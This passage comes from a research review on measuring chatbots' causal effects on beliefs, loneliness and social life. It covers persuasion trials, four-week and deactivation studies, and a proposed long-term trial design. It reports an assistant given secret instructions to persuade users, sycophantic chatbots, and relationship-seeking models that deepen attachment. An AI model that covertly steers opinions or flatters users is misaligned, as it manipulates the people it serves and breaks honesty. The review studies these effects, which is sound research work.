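The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested a chatbot against a three-minute video in which a teacher explained his support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.349. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. In a second experiment on three issues, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did slightly better than the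 chatbot on one of the two measures and matched it on the other. These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models might beat the same videos, as they beat the debaters.

A web search is the natural alternative to a chatbot for people who want information. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) randomly assigned Americans to get ChatGPT, Google Search or no help before they answered questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people with Google, although they reported better comprehension.

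Luettgau and colleagues ran trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by about the same amount in both groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the inaccurate claims in the persuasion trials, because the search trials tested belief in a fixed list of statements, while the persuasion trials checked whatever the chatbot said. A person can learn several true facts from a chatbot and still come away with a slanted view because, as Rand told Waldron, accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Equal gains in knowledge therefore don't show that chatbots and search engines have the same effect on opinions.

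### Simulated people as targets

Trials with thousands of participants are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the person with another language model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, describes tests in which a "voter", either a human or a language model, gives an opinion, talks with the persuading model for several rounds and then gives a final opinion. The persuasion counts as successful if the voter's opinion moves significantly toward the persuader's side.

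Researchers decide what each simulated voter is like, as they do with the sock puppets in the YouTube audits. They can also repeat a conversation thousands of times or try arguments that would be unethical to use on people. But the YouTube audits record real recommendations, whereas a persuasion test measures the listener's reaction, which in a simulation is itself a model's output. The test can make a chatbot look more dangerous or safer than it is if simulated voters are easier or harder to persuade than real ones. Simulated voters also don't get bored and leave the conversation unless someone programs them to.

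Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have some evidence on how well a model can stand in for a listener. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This moved people 2.3 points further with openly available models, but only about 0.6 points further on average with models that commercial developers had already refined. The predictor distinguished stronger replies from weaker ones to some extent, but it was trained on data from tens of thousands of people doing the same task. No comparable test has been done on simulated voters without such data.

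Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a different kind of simulation, which greatly overestimated how often basic income would come up in real use. They replayed opening messages that participants had written, running 100 test conversations for each version of the assistant. The assistant brought up basic income in 30 percent of conversations when instructed to argue for the policy and 23 percent when instructed to argue against it. In live use, the subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. One reason may be that many of the replayed messages came from a month in which the researchers paid participants for set tasks, including research on economic data. The test also understated the difference between the two versions. In live use, participants with the favorable version had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for the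 others.

### How developers test for manipulation

AI companies have used several substitutes for measuring whether people change their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticize OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model, which relied mainly on how persuasive human raters found the model's messages. Such ratings rarely match a message's actual effect. Anthropic's test from the same year measured the right outcome by asking people for their opinion before and after they read an argument. But the published description left parts of the design unclear, and the comparison of human and AI arguments may have been biased because the two did not always address the same claims.

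The companies have since disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for. It said it would handle persuasion through usage rules, including restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

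Any such threshold depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The best models moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Earlier models beat a written argument by about 3 points, and an older model did barely better than a teacher's video. The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It prohibits manipulative techniques that lead people to a decision "they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover. Tappin notes that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. A regulator who compares a chatbot with no contact would find more influence than one who compares it with the advertisement the voter would have seen instead.

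## Assigning people to use a chatbot for weeks

Most of the persuasion trials measured the effects of one arranged conversation. If everyday use of a chatbot affects people's beliefs or social lives, the effect probably builds up slowly. The most direct way to measure it is to assign people to use a chatbot, or go without one, for weeks.

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of sustained chatbot use, a randomized trial and an analysis of ChatGPT's records.

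### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal prompt each day (such as what they were grateful for), and some got an impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The team measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes harm.

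People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with more problematic use, and they socialized less (P < 0.0001 for all four associations). But the study did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore observational, even though the trial was randomized, and lonely people may simply have talked longer.

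Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's age, gender and loneliness at the start. This helps, but it doesn't account for anything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also turned to the chatbot more. The adjustment is even weaker for emotional dependence, because the team first measured it after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

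The results for voice and text come closer to a randomized comparison. At average levels of use, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. However, the team adjusted these comparisons for time spent, and the voices changed time spent. The expressive-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day and the text group 4.4. Suppose a voice adds two minutes a day to everyone's use. Someone who talks for six minutes would then have typed for only four, so they are a less keen user than someone who types for six. If keen users tend to become lonelier for other reasons, voice will look beneficial even if it has no effect. Comparing the groups as assigned, without the adjustment, avoids this problem.

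The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing tool at several institutions, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people who had the tool. Only the difference between the groups is an effect of the tool. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the whole decline to it.

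### What the usage records add

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied people who were using ChatGPT as they chose. Software checked over 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection, without anyone reading them. The team followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, for three months. It also received 4,076 survey responses.

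The "power users" in this study had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages sent on at least one day. The team compared them with a random sample of other voice users, whom it calls control users, although it did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Power users' conversations contained more emotional signs, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. These findings help describe who uses ChatGPT emotionally, but they do not show what heavy use does to people, because the team picked its heavy users by how much they had chosen to use the product. The survey respondents were also self-selected, since answering was voluntary, and the invitation appeared only on the website, while voice mode had launched on phones.

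The two studies together show how self-selection can look like an effect of talking aloud. In a preliminary analysis of about 399,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text, text conversations contained the most emotional signs. The comparison is imperfect, because the trial counted signs per message, set some of the topics and used customized voices. But the most likely reason for most of the reversal is that, outside the trial, people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

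Following the same people over time does not remove this kind of selection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. But among people who kept using social chatbots, intensity of use at one survey did not predict wellbeing at the next. Those who continued are a selected group, since it excludes anyone who felt worse and quit.

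### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the design of the Facebook deactivation studies. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned half to stay off them for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

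Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the one-day group, and people in the two-week group reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD). The team detected no change in emotional state, general wellbeing or working time. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the effect is unlikely to come from replacing a digital companion. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

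This is better evidence that chatbot use can cause loneliness than the correlation in the four-week trial, but it has weaknesses. Only 74 percent of the one-day group completed the last survey of the intervention period, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this and got similar results. They had also chosen a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times the size of those they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

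If each extra minute of chatbot use made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. But the benefit did not vary with daily time (a coefficient of 0.002), and it was larger for people who had held accounts longer. Participants estimated their own daily time, and the sample was too small for more than rough comparisons between subgroups. Still, the pattern fits the idea that much of the earlier correlation reflected who chose to talk longer.

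### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Other trials give everyone a chatbot and vary its behavior. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of the Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, disclosed things about themselves and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest were formal and avoided one. The researchers separately randomized whether people discussed personal topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

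In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But attachment increased, with people who used the relationship-seeking versions reporting more sadness when conversations ended (6.0 points) and a greater intention to seek AI companionship in the future (5.8 points). They also moved 4.9 points toward believing that AI systems really are conscious. After a month, they showed no detectable benefit in emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10).

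If one of these participants later signed up for a companion app, the app would record the sign-up as the user's own choice, just as X does when its algorithm prompts someone to follow an account.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one or a challenging one, or to use no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), although they spent no less time with other people. The team had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating.

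In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Most gave reasons such as feeling understood rather than the quality of the advice. The team measured preferences in one group of people and effects in another, so nobody knows whether the people who would choose a sycophantic chatbot are also the ones it affects most.

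The longest of these trials on political beliefs is the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which an assistant secretly tried to persuade users. Views on basic income shifted by an average of 0.034 SD (interval from about zero to 0.069). Because 40 percent of the treated group never encountered the topic, the local average treatment effect was larger, at 0.068 SD. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any further.

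The treated group found even this restrained assistant more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it (0.11 SD). Outside an experiment, some of these people would have stopped using it, which limits how long a persuasive chatbot can influence people who notice its bias.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to hide the AI-written summaries above Google's search results from some of 1,065 Americans for two weeks. On searches that would produce a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 among people who could not. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8 percent in ProMarket. Hiding the summaries did not change people's satisfaction with their searches, and the study did not measure beliefs.

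*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested mock search pages on 2,004 people. Their attitudes and support for policies moved toward whichever side the AI summary emphasized, but each person saw only one page. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzed an experiment in which The Washington Post showed AI answers above its own search results to some of 37,561 readers. The experiment measured how the answers affected which news people read over weeks of real searching, but neither study measured beliefs after that kind of use.

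### Why a chatbot has no chronological feed

The posts in a feed exist with or without the ranking algorithm, so researchers can compare the ranked feed with a newest-first one, though the comparison is imperfect. Chatbots offer no equivalent comparison, because without the model there are no replies. Search falls in between, since the ordinary results remain when the AI summary is removed.

Every chatbot trial therefore has to devise its own comparison. Zhao and colleagues compared use with abstention, Kirk and colleagues compared a warm model with a cold one, and Velez and colleagues compared an assistant given secret instructions with the same assistant without them. Their results are compatible. Giving up AI can make people less lonely, perhaps because they ask other people for help, while warm and cold chatbots leave people equally lonely because both answer their questions.

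Unlike a post, each chatbot reply is also written for a single person. Bakshy and colleagues could score a Facebook story by who had shared it, but researchers studying a chatbot have to classify the text of its replies. They usually do this with another language model, whose errors then affect the results.

A chatbot with memory builds up a history of the user over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people easily noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 without the feature. Yet memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people seeking advice, found that personalization changed how they sought advice and shared information. In both studies, the histories were far shorter than the years of use that many people have accumulated. On X, effects carried over through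 the accounts people followed. With a chatbot, they could carry over through its stored memory and the user's own habits, and researchers can delete only the memory at the end of a trial.

### Using the system's own randomness

Chatbots do have one feature that helps researchers. Asked the same thing twice, most will give two different replies, because the software picks words partly at random. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, treat each such pick as a tiny experiment on one person. They show that a company's ordinary records can reveal the effect of a feature of its replies, such as friendliness, if it logs two more things for each interaction:

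- a reply (or a video, or a product) that the system could have shown but did not;
- the ratio of the probability of the unshown item to the probability of the shown one.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot drafts two replies to each user who describes a quarrel. One affirms the user's view and the other is balanced. The software picks one at random, with higher odds for the reply it predicts the user will like. Afterwards, users rate how certain they are of being right, from 0 to 100.

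| Invented figures | 100 confident users | 100 doubtful users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the affirming reply | 80% | 20% |
| Certainty after the affirming reply | 70 | 44 |
| Certainty after the balanced reply | 66 | 40 |

The affirming reply raises everyone's certainty by 4 points. But 80 of the 100 people who see it are confident users, so their average certainty is 64.8, compared with 45.2 among people who see the balanced reply. A simple comparison finds a gap of 19.6 points, but 15.6 of those points come from self-selection, because the software chooses each person's reply based on its predictions about them.

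The logged ratio corrects this. Researchers weight each person's answer by 1 divided by the probability of the reply they saw, which equals 1 plus the ratio. A confident user who saw the affirming reply has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and a weight of 1.25. A confident user who saw the balanced one has a ratio of 4 and a weight of 5. Doubtful users get the same weights in reverse. The weighted averages are 57 after the affirming reply and 53 after the balanced one, which gives the true difference of 4 points. The researchers don't need to know who was confident, because the probabilities already reflect everything about the users that influenced the software's choice.

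Athey and colleagues drop pairs in which both replies affirm the user, because these pairs contain no information about affirmation. They also exclude users who almost always get the same kind of reply, since a few of these users would receive enormous weights.

If nobody logged the probabilities, researchers can sometimes rerun the model on the same prompt until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a fixed number of times. The weight is the number of runs divided by that count. If it takes 20 runs to get five affirming replies, the weight is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. This works only with the same model version, instructions and settings, so it may not be possible after a company retires the model.

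The method estimates the effect of affirming replies as this chatbot writes them. If those replies also tend to be shorter or warmer, the estimate includes the effects of length and warmth. A company deciding whether to steer its model toward such replies may want this combined estimate. The method is less suited to measuring slow influence, because it compares two replies at one point in a history that earlier replies have already shaped. It cannot show what the user would be like without the chatbot.

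### A trial for people who chose the chatbot

No trial described here measures how months of ordinary use change the beliefs of people who would pick a chatbot for themselves. A new study could do so by combining existing methods.

1. **Name the alternative.** The comparison group would use a search engine with AI summaries hidden. Without that step its members would keep reading AI answers, which Google offered on about 42 percent of searches in the study by Agarwal and Sen.
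2. **Run separate experiments on new and existing users.** Existing users would keep their chatbot or give it up for twelve weeks. People who have never used one regularly would receive one or not. Zhao and colleagues warn that the pool of non-users is shrinking, so the second experiment will become harder each year.
3. **Switch some people back.** After twelve weeks, a random half of the new users would lose the chatbot again. Comparing them with people who never had it would test directly whether any effect persists.
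4. **Add a free-choice group.** The experiment on new users would include a third group that gets its pick, as in the partisan news trials, to estimate the effect on people who would choose the chatbot.
5. **Record the system.** The researchers would log the model version, its instructions and the contents of its memory, along with an unshown reply and its probability ratio. A company might update its model in the middle of the trial, as Meta changed its ordinary feed in 2020, and the log would show when.
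6. **Follow up after use ends.** Surveys at three and twelve months would show whether effects fade, as the effects of single persuasive conversations mostly did.

The choice group matters less for existing users, who have already chosen, and would be most useful among newcomers. But newcomers assigned against their wishes may quit or not comply. Agarwal and Sen also redirected some participants to Google's conversational AI Mode for all their searches. Many dropped out, and others installed software to get around the change.

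Velez and colleagues knew which way their assistant was arguing, so they could measure movement in that direction. An ordinary chatbot that flatters its users might push liberals left and conservatives right, leaving the average unchanged. The surveys would therefore have to measure how far people move from their own starting views, as well as the average direction. This would require asking the same questions before the trial, which the X experiment did not do for its policy questions.

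Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, somewhat more than the shift that Velez and colleagues found, would take about 6,300 people in each of two equal groups. This assumes the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level, for which the number needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in SD.

| Step | People per group |
|---|---|
| Compare final answers only (15.7 ÷ 0.05²) | 6,300 |
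| Adjust for answers given before the trial, which explain 64% of the variation | 2,300 |
| Allow for assignment changing use by only 75% | 4,000 |
| Allow for 30% leaving before the final survey | 5,700 |

Asking the questions beforehand has the largest effect on the number of people needed. The assumption of 64 percent is cautious, since the margins of error that Velez and colleagues report imply a figure nearer 80 percent for their questions. Incomplete compliance means the study needs more people, because it shrinks the difference between the groups to 0.0375 SD and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

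Two groups of existing users and two of new users would require about 23,000 people, before adding a choice group. Paying 5,700 existing users $40 a week to avoid the chatbot for twelve weeks would alone cost about $2.7 million. The test of whether effects last would be slightly less sensitive, detecting effects of about 0.06 SD, because only half of the new users would lose the chatbot. The estimate for people who would choose the chatbot would be even less precise. If 60 percent of new users would choose it, dividing the estimate by 0.6 would widen the margin of error by two-thirds, and matching the original precision would take nearly three times as many people. Like the other trials that randomize individuals, this one could not measure population-wide effects.
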